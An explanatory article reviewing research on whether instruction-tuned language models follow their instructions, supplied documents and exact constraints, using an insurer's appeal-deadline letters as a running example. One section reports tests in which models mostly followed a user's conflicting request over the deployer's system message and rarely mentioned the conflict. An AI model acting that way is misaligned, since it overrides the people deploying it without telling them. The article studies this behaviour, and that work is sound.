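Without instructions, the models kept 84% of the improvement. Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a list of the allowed responses and replaced the content of each trial with vague phrases, such as "some points" for a number. Retention fell to −12%, which means the models did worse than guessing. With only the list and the past choices, retention was −26%. The odd wording may explain part of the drop, since the models had never seen such prompts in training. But past choices alone were not enough on average, although Xie and Zhu's result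 held on the two sequential tasks they had examined.

These models therefore relied heavily on the details of each trial and only a little on the instructions, most likely because the instructions were mostly redundant. Participants in the same experiment generally had much the same instructions, and the wording of the trials already showed which experiment it was. As with the insurer's policies, relying on the instructions would have done little to reduce the loss.

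### Why accuracy on held-out examples isn't enough

Developers usually check a tuned model on held-out examples, meaning examples from the same source that they kept out of training. This can't reveal whether the model follows its instructions if the instructions are redundant in the test examples too. Let i be the instruction, x the rest of the prompt and y the correct output. If x always determines i, then

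p(y | x, i) = p(y | x)

and the best model that ignores the instruction scores exactly as well as the best model that uses it. Adding more examples of the same kind won't separate them. If x nearly always determines i, the two models differ only on the exceptions, like the insurer's 14-day letters.

Centaur's held-out participants had done the same experiments as its training participants, so their data couldn't show whether the model still followed instructions. The new experiments were a harder test, but their instructions also agreed with the trials that followed. Researchers can't tell from any held-out score what Centaur would do if the instructions and trials disagreed.

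Models with similar held-out scores can also differ widely on new experiments. Oh and Gobet's eight main models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on held-out participants, but their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new experiments. All fourteen models in the study beat the best untuned model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

Likelihood scores also don't test how well a model generates text on its own. Musslick (2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next response from their past responses, which Centaur's main test measured, and generating plausible behaviour independently. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on its own in three kinds of task, and in one it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. But the loss on an insurer's held-out letters measures only prediction, because it scores each token given everything the employee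 had written up to that point, while the deployed model has to continue from its own text.

### Remove, contradict or swap the instruction

A direct test changes the governing instruction, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and checks whether the output changes as it should.

The simplest change is to remove the policy from the prompt. The model should then indicate that the deadline is missing or leave a blank. If it still writes 30, the insurer has reason to doubt that the number came from the policy. This test can mislead if something else in the prompt reveals the deadline, such as a product name in the claim.

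A prompt whose parts contradict each other can show which part the model follows. This tests fidelity only if the tester has decided which part the model should follow, and with Centaur that was unclear. The insurer can make it clear by stating in its instructions that the attached policy overrides the usual deadline, then attaching a policy with a different deadline.

Swapping one detail for another is usually the cleanest change, because both versions have a known right answer. The insurer could make three copies of a real claim, one with a policy that sets a 30-day deadline, one with a 14-day deadline, and one with a number that never appears in the training letters, such as 23. A model that has only learned two standard deadlines could get the first two right, but it would have to use the policy to write 23.

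The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the customer's name, and check that the deadline stays the same. In a similar test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. Their models' predictions hardly changed when the trials were unrelated to each other, but did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

It is best to score the copies of a claim together and count a pass only if every deadline is right. If the correct deadlines in each pair are 30 and 14 days, a model that always writes 30 gets half the letters right but none of the pairs. The same design works for familiar puzzles and clinical questions with a changed detail.

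A model does not pass just because its output probabilities change. Suppose swapping the policy raises the probability of "14" from 1% to 20%. The model has responded to the policy, much as Centaur responded to its instructions when it did better with the original ones, but it will still usually give the customer the wrong deadline.

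## Does a tuned model rely on the document it is given or on its memory?

The insurer's model can get an appeal deadline from the policy in its prompt or from its *parametric knowledge*, the information stored in its weights, which now includes many letters with a 30-day deadline. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a *knowledge conflict*, and *context reliance* is how often the model follows the supplied text in such cases. Fine-tuning can raise or lower context reliance, depending largely on whether the model could have answered its training examples without the attached documents.

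### Testing with false documents

If a document agrees with what the model remembers, a correct answer could have come from either. Tests of context reliance therefore mostly use documents that contradict the model's memory. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, built three sets of them:

- Biographies of 500 real people, in which a program had swapped details such as names and achievements.
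- 400 questions about invented world events, each with a passage written by ChatGPT. The answers sit at different places in the passages, so a model can't succeed by copying the opening.
- Famous quotations with a new ending. The instruction might ask for a phrase ending in "heavy" and then supply "Absence makes the heart grow", which most people would finish with "fonder".

The score is the share of outputs that contain the answer from the prompt, so a model passes by repeating something false.

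### Reliance rises, then falls

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with about 7 billion parameters on general instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. The context reliance of Llama2-7B rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The same rise and fall appeared in all three model families and with all three datasets.

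The models' average score on standard tests of math, general knowledge, science and reading comprehension kept improving long after context reliance had started to drop. A developer who stopped training when that average peaked would get a model well past its best at following documents. The reading comprehension test doesn't detect this decline because its passages state real facts, so memory also helps the model answer the questions.

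The tuned model's reliance on documents rose early in training, then lost most of that gain, ending slightly above the base model's. On the quotations, reliance peaked well before the model had gone through the data once, so the drop wasn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its examples too closely after seeing them many times. Telling the model in the prompt to put the document ahead of its own knowledge didn't prevent the drop.

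### Which examples cause the fall

Fine-tuning shifted the model toward memory in general, including on facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Goyal and colleagues checked whether the model was instead memorizing more facts during fine-tuning, which then competed with the test documents. They used a test in which a false historical passage implies, for instance, that the capital of France is Lyon. About 5% of Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, mentions countries or their capitals. When they removed those examples and trained again, the model's reliance on the document still rose and then fell.

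Reliance on the document also dropped when the researchers trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that come with one, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that too few training examples came with a document.

Whether the model needed the document did matter. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for, the model can answer from memory, so an overview of his career adds nothing. Other examples become easy partway through the answer. If the prompt asks for the top five scorers from a country named in the document, the model can guess the country from the first player's name and fill in the rest, because during training it receives the correct answer up to each token.

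Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each answer without the document, then removed the 25% of examples it predicted best. When they trained the model on the rest, its reliance on context barely dropped on Alpaca and did not drop on SQuAD. Scores on standard tests were lower than with the full Alpaca dataset, which the researchers expected because they had removed so much data.

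### Why the effect comes in two phases

Their explanation is that different examples affect the weights most at different stages of training. As with the insurer's letters, an example's effect depends on how far the probability of the correct answer is below 1. Suppose that early in training the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on examples that need the document and 0.6 on examples it can answer from memory. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.4, so the examples that need the document have more effect, and the model learns to use the document. Later the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.90. The gaps are then 0.02 and 0.10, so the examples it can answer from memory have five times the effect. If the quickest way to improve on those is to rely on memory, the model moves back toward doing so.

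The researchers prove that this can happen in a very small model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score it gives to a possible answer y is

score(y) = a_c · v_c(y) + a_s · v_s(y) + a_r · v_r(y)

where a_c, a_s and a_r are the shares of attention on the three tokens, and v_c(y), for example, is how strongly the context token favors the answer y. Parametric knowledge sits in v_s. If the model memorized Thailand's capital in pre-training, the token "Thailand" favors "Bangkok" with no help from the context.

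The argument then runs as follows:

1. For an example that needs the context, the subject favors no answer over any other. Only more attention to the context can lower the loss.
2. These examples start with a high loss, so the first training step moves attention from the subject to the context.
3. Their loss falls. Most of the remaining push comes from examples whose answers the model has memorized, where by assumption the subject favors the right answer more strongly than the context does.
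4. The next step therefore moves attention back to the subject.

All context tokens share a component that marks them as context, and all subject tokens share a different one. Attention responds to these shared components, so when training shifts attention for one fact, it does so for every other fact too. This would explain why the model also relied less on the context for facts outside the fine-tuning data. If the context names Chiang Mai as Thailand's capital, the probability of "Chiang Mai" relative to "Bangkok" rises after the first step and falls after the second.

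The problem gets worse when training includes examples that ask for a memorized fact with no context, because these increase the pull toward the subject. It also gets worse if training can change the v terms, because the model then gradually memorizes the answers to examples that once needed the context.

The proof covers two training steps and assumes that examples needing the context are at least as common as the others. It shows that the effect can arise from ordinary training, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in a real model. Goyal and colleagues found that attention to the context rose and then fell in a full-sized Llama model, though they draw no causal conclusion from that.

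On this account, the insurer would need to do more than attach the right policy to every training letter, because the model would have written the right number in nearly all of them even without the policy. To filter the letters, the insurer would have to measure the model's loss on the deadline alone.

### Partial fixes

If examples that agree with memory cause the problem, examples that contradict memory might help. Goyal and colleagues expanded Alpaca by 10% with documents in which names had been swapped. Context reliance improved notably on the altered biographies, which resemble the added documents, but not on the altered quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, probably because the new examples discouraged answers that match known facts, even when the passage supports them. The added examples made little difference in a larger dataset, where they came to only 1%.

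The researchers also tried training only the weights that determine where attention goes, which leaves stored facts mostly unchanged. This helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or the quotations, and it could lower scores on standard tests.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar diagnosis in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They found that fine-tuned models got worse at using information from the user's text when the prompt was in chat format, which marks each part as the user's or the assistant's. They traced this to training conversations in which the assistant's reply barely depends on what the user wrote. They kept those conversations but added an indicator to the examples that do depend on the user's text, so that the model would learn to treat the two kinds differently. On four tasks and three models, this recovered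 much of the lost ability without harming general instruction following.

### Training with documents and without them

Fine-tuning data can also be designed to teach a model from the start to use the documents it is given. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned two copies of each of three base models on the same 29,000 examples. One copy's training data included relevant passages next to the sentences they supported, while the other's contained only the instructions and answers. When both copies were given documents at test time, the copy trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 question-answering datasets.

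The gap was widest on a dataset whose documents contradict well-known facts, where training with passages raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points, including from 54.1% to 75.1% with Llama 2. It did not help everywhere, and it lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 10 points on one of the other datasets. The models' attention also shifted toward the document, as expected. While writing an answer, the copy trained with passages attended mostly to the document for 60.6% of its tokens, compared with 23.6% for the other copy, which attended mostly to what it had already written.

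This is consistent with the rise and fall in reliance that Goyal and colleagues saw. Lee and colleagues compared only finished models, so reliance may have peaked and dropped within each run. They found that models trained with documents use them more at the end of training.

They also trained models on counterfactual data, in which both the document and the answer contradict what the model had already learned. A model trained only on the false answers tended to memorize them and forget the true ones. A model trained with the documents in its prompt kept more of its original knowledge and memorized less of the false material. It also did better whenever a document was available, whether the document was true or false. Apparently, a model has less need to store a surprising answer in its weights when a passage explains it.

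The insurer could apply this by swapping deadlines in its training letters as well as its test letters, making the same change in the policy each time. Given the quotation results, though, it shouldn't expect training on deadlines to make the model follow every other clause.

Some methods train for reliance more directly. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* splits a document into single statements and uses a small classifier, which reads the model's internal state, to flag those that conflict with its memory. Fine-tuning then uses a combined loss,

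loss = (1 − λ) × (usual loss) + λ × (attention missing from flagged statements)

where λ sets the balance. On one set of questions with altered documents, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.0% to 91.7% exact answers. Preference training on faithful answers reached 76.7%, but the same method did nothing for Qwen3-8B. A specially designed prompt with no training at all got Llama to 74.7%, so part of what tuning adds may be available more cheaply.

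Unlike the ordinary supervised loss, this loss includes a term meant to encourage the model to use the document. The term rewards attention to the document, but a model can attend to a clause and still misapply it. About one answer in twelve remained wrong.

### Real documents and remembered answers

Tests that use documents with swapped facts may exaggerate how often models ignore what they read. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) asked each model questions without a document, kept the ones it got wrong, and asked them again with a genuine document that contained the correct answer. Llama2-7B stuck to its wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, averaged over six datasets. In earlier research with swapped names, models had kept their remembered answers in up to 20% of cases on one of these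 datasets and 75% on another.

Memory still interfered in one situation, when a model's wrong answer also appeared in the document. The model was then more likely to keep that answer. For example, a model that remembered Beyoncé as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show might still name her after reading a passage that gives Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To confirm the cause, the researchers added each model's wrong answer to the end of the document under the label "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer 7.9 percentage points more often.

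Fine-tuning on the task reduced this effect. After Kortukov and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B on the training portion of each dataset, it kept its wrong answer 1.2% of the time, and the planted answer added 4.3 points instead of 7.9. Correct answers rose from 77% to 86% on average. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, tuning made the model slightly more likely to keep its wrong answer, whether or not that answer was planted. But in general, training a model to extract answers from documents made it better at doing so, roughly as Lee and colleagues found.

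A remembered answer does the most harm when it also appears in the document, and a real insurance policy is quite likely to contain it. For example, a model might remember a 30-day appeal deadline when the policy gives customers 14 days to appeal and 30 days to pay a late premium.

### The same attention heads with different weights

Instruction tuning could change how much a model relies on context by creating new mechanisms for handling conflicts between the prompt and memory, or by adjusting mechanisms the base model already has. To find out which, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had traced the choice between prompt and memory to a small number of attention heads in the later layers. Some of these, called context heads, mainly promote the answer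 in the prompt, while others, called memory heads, mainly promote the remembered one.

Of the ten heads that most influenced the choice between the text and memory in each base model, eight or nine were also in the top ten after tuning. When the researchers suppressed the five strongest context heads in the base models, the share of prompts on which the models followed the text fell by 0.31 to 0.83. Suppressing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The tuned models used much the same heads as before but gave the remembered answer more weight.

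How much this changed the output depended on how the false claim was written. In one version, the prompt stated the claim in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeated the start of that sentence for the model to complete. The other version added a short passage describing his NBA career. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false text.

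| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Tuning made the models much less likely to repeat a bare false sentence but hardly affected what they did with a fuller one. Pandere and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject an unsupported falsehood, but a tuned model might also reject a true, surprising fact stated just as briefly. For example, a retrieval system might take only "The appeal period is 14 days" from a policy and put it in a prompt. These results suggest including the surrounding clause, although that would also make a wrong clause more persuasive.

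These models were small, every answer was one token long, and most of the questions were about athletes and their sports. The prompts also left out the chat format that people normally use with tuned models, which is where Wang and colleagues saw the loss of context awareness. How far the numbers apply to a deployed assistant is therefore unclear.

Larger models seem to behave quite differently. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave several commercial and open models a question preceded by one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in that sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The contrast may be due to the models' size, or to the fact that they were answering questions in a chat. The comparison included no base models, so it doesn't show what tuning contributed.

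The large models resisted the false sentence more when they had already answered. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. So if a customer asks a deployed assistant about the deadline and it replies "30 days" before anyone attaches the policy, it is more likely to keep to 30 days than if the policy had been there from the beginning. All five models in the study also resisted more on better-known facts.

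Jeripity Venkata also found that the wording of the task could override all this. The models followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Specifying which source takes precedence takes little effort and is worth doing, even though it was not enough to correct the smaller models that Goyal and colleagues tested.

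### Small models and the law of Bangladesh

Knowledge conflicts arise easily in legal work because similar statutes differ between countries. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied three sizes of Qwen3.5 on Bangladeshi law. Without statutes in the prompt, the untuned models repeatedly answered from Indian law, citing India's 1973 code of criminal procedure where Bangladesh's 1898 code applies.

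The researchers wrote 2,165 training questions in Bangla and English. Each training prompt contained the statute section that governed the answer, often with similar sections as distractors, in the layout later used for retrieved statutes. They then tested the models on the 2022 and 2023 bar exams in both languages, with and without retrieved statutes. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all three runs.

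Fine-tuning almost completely stopped the models from answering Bangla questions mostly in English. The smallest model did this 53.2% of the time before tuning and 0.7% of the time afterward, and the larger models improved about as much. Output language is among the behaviors that fine-tuning changes most reliably.

The effect on exam scores was less uniform. These are average scores out of 100, calculated from the results that Mahadi and colleagues report for each exam:

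| Model size | Untuned, no statutes | Untuned, with statutes | Tuned, no statutes | Tuned, with statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| 2 billion | 9.5 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 22.5 | 29.1 | 18.0 | 28.3 |

Supplying statutes barely helped the two smaller models before tuning but raised their scores by about 8 points afterward. This is decent evidence that the models learned to make some use of the supplied text. Some of the improvement was in consistency, though. With one kind of retrieval on the 2022 English exam, tuning raised the smallest model's score from 2 to 34 under the strict rule, but only from 32 to 53 when two correct runs out of three were enough.

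At 4 billion parameters, statutes also helped the tuned model more than the untuned one, by 10 points compared with 7. The gain was larger only because the tuned model did worse without statutes. With them, it scored slightly lower than before tuning, so the larger gain isn't a sign that it had learned to use the law better. Overall, tuning made no statistically detectable difference at this size. The researchers suspect this was because of their training settings, which they had chosen for the smallest model.

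Choosing the correct option doesn't prove that the model used the statute, and Mahadi and colleagues describe its reliance on the statute as unverified. The exams cover only the law as it stands, so checking for reliance would require a swap test with an altered statute.

### When the document is missing or wrong

The more a model relies on documents, the worse it tends to do without a good one. Lee and colleagues found that models trained with passages did worse than models trained without them on questions that came with no document. Training on a roughly equal mix of examples with and without passages gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models, and choosing between them based on whether a question came with a document, worked better still.

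In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) measured the trade-off more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's own field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better on questions with helpful documents, but they did worse on questions with no documents and were misled more often by documents that supported a wrong answer. Since the number of documents was constant, these differences came from the documents' relevance rather than the amount of text.

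The researchers then trained only some of the weights, always with eight relevant documents. Models with only their attention weights trained gained more from good documents but were more easily misled by bad ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which other research associates with stored facts, produced models that did better with no document and whose performance dropped less with misleading ones. So a developer can partly control how much a model relies on the document rather than its memory, but neither choice was best in every condition.

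Uzunoglu and colleagues count following a misleading document as a failure, whereas Goyal and colleagues count it as a success. Both are reasonable because the right behavior depends on the task. A tool that extracts information from clinical notes should keep what the patient reported, but a medical assistant that finds an obvious misprint in a dosage table should not repeat it.

The insurer's letter must follow the policy that applies to the customer, which may not be the one in the prompt. Suppose the insurer shortened an appeal window from 30 days to 14, but the retrieval system attached last year's version. A model that follows its attachments perfectly would write 30 days. Sending each case to one of two models wouldn't help, since a document is present. A run-time check of the letter against the attached policy would also miss the error, because both give 30 days.

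## Does instruction tuning improve compliance with exact constraints?

General instruction tuning makes a model better at answering requests, but it doesn't reliably improve compliance with exact constraints, such as a word limit or a banned word. Training directly on such constraints produces larger gains, but these carry over only partly to new kinds of constraint. A model that meets a constraint may also do the rest of the task badly.

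### What IFEval and IFBench measure

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts. Each prompt sets an ordinary writing task or question and adds at least one constraint from a list of 25 types. The model might have to write at least 400 words, use a keyword three times, reply only in lowercase or avoid commas. A short program checks each constraint, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

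IFEval has two main scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. If one prompt has three constraints and another has one, a model that misses one of the three scores 75% per instruction and 50% per prompt. GPT-4 scored 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt in November 2023. The prompt-level score is closer to what a deployer needs, since a letter that breaks one rule is faulty. The gap between the two scores tends to grow as prompts contain more constraints.

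Both scores also have a loose version, which rechecks a failed answer after removing asterisks used for bold type, or the first or last line, where models often put remarks like "Sure, here it is". This allows a correct postscript in bold to pass, but it can also pass an answer that meets its word limit only after a line is removed. GPT-4's loose scores were about two points higher.

IFEval no longer separates the best models well. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists a top score of 95.0%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and an average of 84.4% across 64 models. These scores may be high partly because models were trained on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly generate training examples for following exact constraints, in at least one case from IFEval's list.

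IFBench has 58 new constraints and takes its tasks from real conversations with chatbots. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

Scores have risen since. Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, puts xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, so the top model still fails about a sixth of the test. Strong models differ more on IFBench than their general ability would suggest. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%, but the leading Claude models at 54.3% to 58.6%. One of those, Claude Opus 4.7, was level with Gemini on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks this is because labs concentrate on coding and tool use, and progress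 there rarely improves instruction following.

### An adapter trained on instructions

Developers often choose an adapter by its label, and "instruction-tuned" suggests that the adapter will improve instruction following. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) tested this by comparing a model with and without two adapters, one trained on instructions and one on numerical reasoning. The numeric score is the share of problems with a correct final number.

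| Model | Numeric score | IFEval, per instruction | IFEval, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.133 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Numeric adapter | 0.309 | 0.271 | 0.179 |
| Instruction adapter | 0.632 | 0.271 | 0.143 |

The instruction adapter raised the numeric score far more than the adapter trained for the numeric task did, but IFEval accuracy fell. Zou speculates that the instruction adapter taught the model to present answers more consistently, which would help on the numeric test but not with strict constraints.

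The fall on IFEval is weak evidence by itself. The three prompt-level scores equal 7, 5 and 4 out of 28, so Zou probably used only about 28 prompts, and the whole drop is three of them. The numeric gain is much too large to dismiss this way.

Zou repeated the comparison with different random seeds, models and adapter settings, and summarized each run in a drift score:

drift score = change in numeric score − change in IFEval prompt-level score

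For the instruction adapter in the table, the score is 0.499 − (−0.107) = 0.606. On Qwen3-8B the score averaged 0.51 over five seeds, and it was positive in nearly every other run. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored −0.04 with one adapter setting and 0.47 with another.

The drift score can be positive even when IFEval accuracy rises. If the numeric score rose by 0.5 and IFEval by 0.1, the drift score would be 0.4. The repeated runs therefore show that the adapter's label was a poor guide to what improved most, but not that such adapters usually make compliance worse.

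The result also depends on the benchmark. The instruction adapter lowered three models' scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on IFBench but raised all three models' scores on FollowBench, which defines instruction following differently.

Choosing better training examples may not be enough to improve compliance with exact constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for selecting the best part of an instruction dataset. Training on the selected data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset produced better scores on IFEval. This is probably because models need to see many kinds of constraints to learn to follow them, and a smaller dataset covers fewer.

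### Obeying the constraint and losing the content

A model can pass a test like IFEval with a much worse answer than it would otherwise have given. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 prompts that called for full explanations, with and without a simple ban on, for example, commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time.

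Judge models then compared each constrained answer with the unconstrained one. The constrained answers were less comprehensive by 14% to 48% on average, depending on the model and the judge. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 tokens to 297. Comprehensiveness fell more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (35%) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (26%).

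A shorter answer can be just as informative, so the researchers also counted claims. They used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and check whether each one appeared in the constrained version. Only 49.8% did. Answers without bullet points kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims.

Human raters also found the constrained answers worse. Ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which were constrained. They scored the constrained answers lower on comprehensiveness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. Ratings of the information in the answers fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of readability and concision.

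The models wrote fuller answers under the same bans when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban. Llama kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when it had to answer and obey the ban in one step. Mistral kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen 59% instead of 13%. This test used only ten prompts and two bans, and length is a rough measure of content. But it suggests that a ban in the prompt leads a tuned model to start on a shorter, plainer kind of answer than the ban requires.

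Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found some support for this inside the models. A simple linear formula could predict much of the variation in answer length from a model's internal state after it had read the prompt and before it had written anything. But the bans themselves shortened the answers, so a formula that only detected whether the prompt contained a ban would also have predicted length fairly well.

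Running the same test on base models shows how much of the loss comes from tuning. The figures are average changes in comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the base models had no systematic loss and that instruction tuning creates the problem. This is convincing for Qwen but less so for Mistral, whose base model lost 24% when it couldn't use "the", only six points less than the tuned model. The base models' unconstrained answers also scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall.

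Ordinary business instructions had similar effects. Asking for a professional tone made Llama's answers 13% less comprehensive and Qwen's 20% less. Telling the models to skip openers such as "Certainly!" made Llama's answers 18% less comprehensive and Qwen's 40% less, and Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113. An insurer that gives its model this instruction might therefore get denial letters that omit part of the reason for the denial.

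The insurer could easily miss this if it graded letters one at a time. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers singly, the bans lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side, the drop was 23%. An incomplete answer can seem fine on its own because every sentence in it is correct. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the single ratings combined four qualities and the paired figure covered only comprehensiveness. Seeing two answers together might also exaggerate the difference between them. Still, the constrained answers lost half the claims, so the 3.5% drop probably understates the damage.

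### Domain tuning and grounding

A model that follows constraints can become worse at following them after fine-tuning for something else. In *RAFT* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on questions and answers from five domains, including business and law. The table shows the models' IFEval scores, averaged over the domains.

| Model | Before | Ordinary domain tuning | RAFT |
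|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 55.5 | 53.4 | 53.9 |

Domain tuning lowered all three averages, but only SmolLM3 lost more than about two points. RAFT, the researchers' own method, restored the first two models fully and recovered about a quarter of the loss in the third. It works in two stages:

1. The original model rewrites each training answer in its own style, so that training has less style to change. A filter rejects rewrites that stray from the original meaning, and another model merges the rest with the original answers.
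2. During training, the tuned model also writes answers of its own. The original model, which can see the reference answer, supplies target probabilities for each token. This keeps the tuned model close to its old behaviour on the kind of text it will actually produce.

RAFT also gave better domain accuracy than ordinary tuning on all three models. Another method, which removes some of the weight changes after training, kept IFEval scores at their original level but lost nearly all the domain gains on two of the models. None of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the size of the losses in larger models is unclear.

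Training for instruction following can also conflict with training to stay faithful to a document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, first tuned LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then tuned it on general instruction data. GPT-4's ratings of how well it followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness to the passages fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks that required it to answer or summarize in its own words. Another model measured faithfulness by checking whether the passage implied each sentence of the answer.

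The prompts for those tasks included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages. So the model became worse at following this instruction even though it got better at following instructions in general. Longer answers explain only part of the drop, because answers that were the same length as the reference or shorter also became much less faithful. Wu and colleagues had removed every example with a supplied passage from their instruction data, so the result fits the previous section's finding that models rely less on documents after training on examples that don't need them.

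Training a model to answer from passages can also make it worse at following instructions. When Wu and colleagues did this with Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned on conversations, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%, partly because its answers had become shorter. Among answers of similar length to the old ones, the drop was 22%.

Mixing both kinds of data reduced the conflict, and a further step called ReSet reduced it more. In ReSet, the model writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them for faithfulness and instruction following, and training continues on the best answers. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over plain mixing, and instruction-following scores held steady. The two aims seem to conflict largely because the usual datasets train models for only one of them.

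### When two instructions conflict

Many assistants receive a system message from the deployer and a separate message from the user. OpenAI's published rules for its models give priority to the deployer's instruction when the two conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models followed that order of precedence. In one test, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five.

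The models obeyed one such constraint 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When two constraints conflicted, the share of answers that followed the one in the system message averaged between 10% and 46%, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's share to 64% on short prompts, but its share was only 41% on longer, more realistic ones. The models rarely mentioned the conflict.

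The models in this test are from around 2024, so current ones may be more reliable. The conflicts were also about format, and granting a user's request for a shorter answer may seem harmless. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that a model will follow a rule over a user's request because the rule is in the system message. If an upset customer asks the insurer's model to confirm a 30-day deadline, the model might confirm it even though the system message says to use the deadline in the policy.

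### Training on the constraints themselves

Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on whether its answers met their constraints, which most of the training described so far never checked. They took ordinary requests and added up to six constraints to each. The model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and programs scored each answer by the constraints it met. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Unlike the supervised loss, this reward depends on whether a finished answer meets its constraints.

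This reinforcement learning method raised Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model from Ai2, from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to about 45% on IFBench. To test whether the algorithm mattered, the researchers also trained with DPO on the same prompts, using the same programs to pick preferred and rejected answers. From the same starting model, reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. Their IFBench scores were close, at 30.6% and 29.3%, so reinforcement learning's advantage in that comparison was mostly on familiar kinds of constraint.

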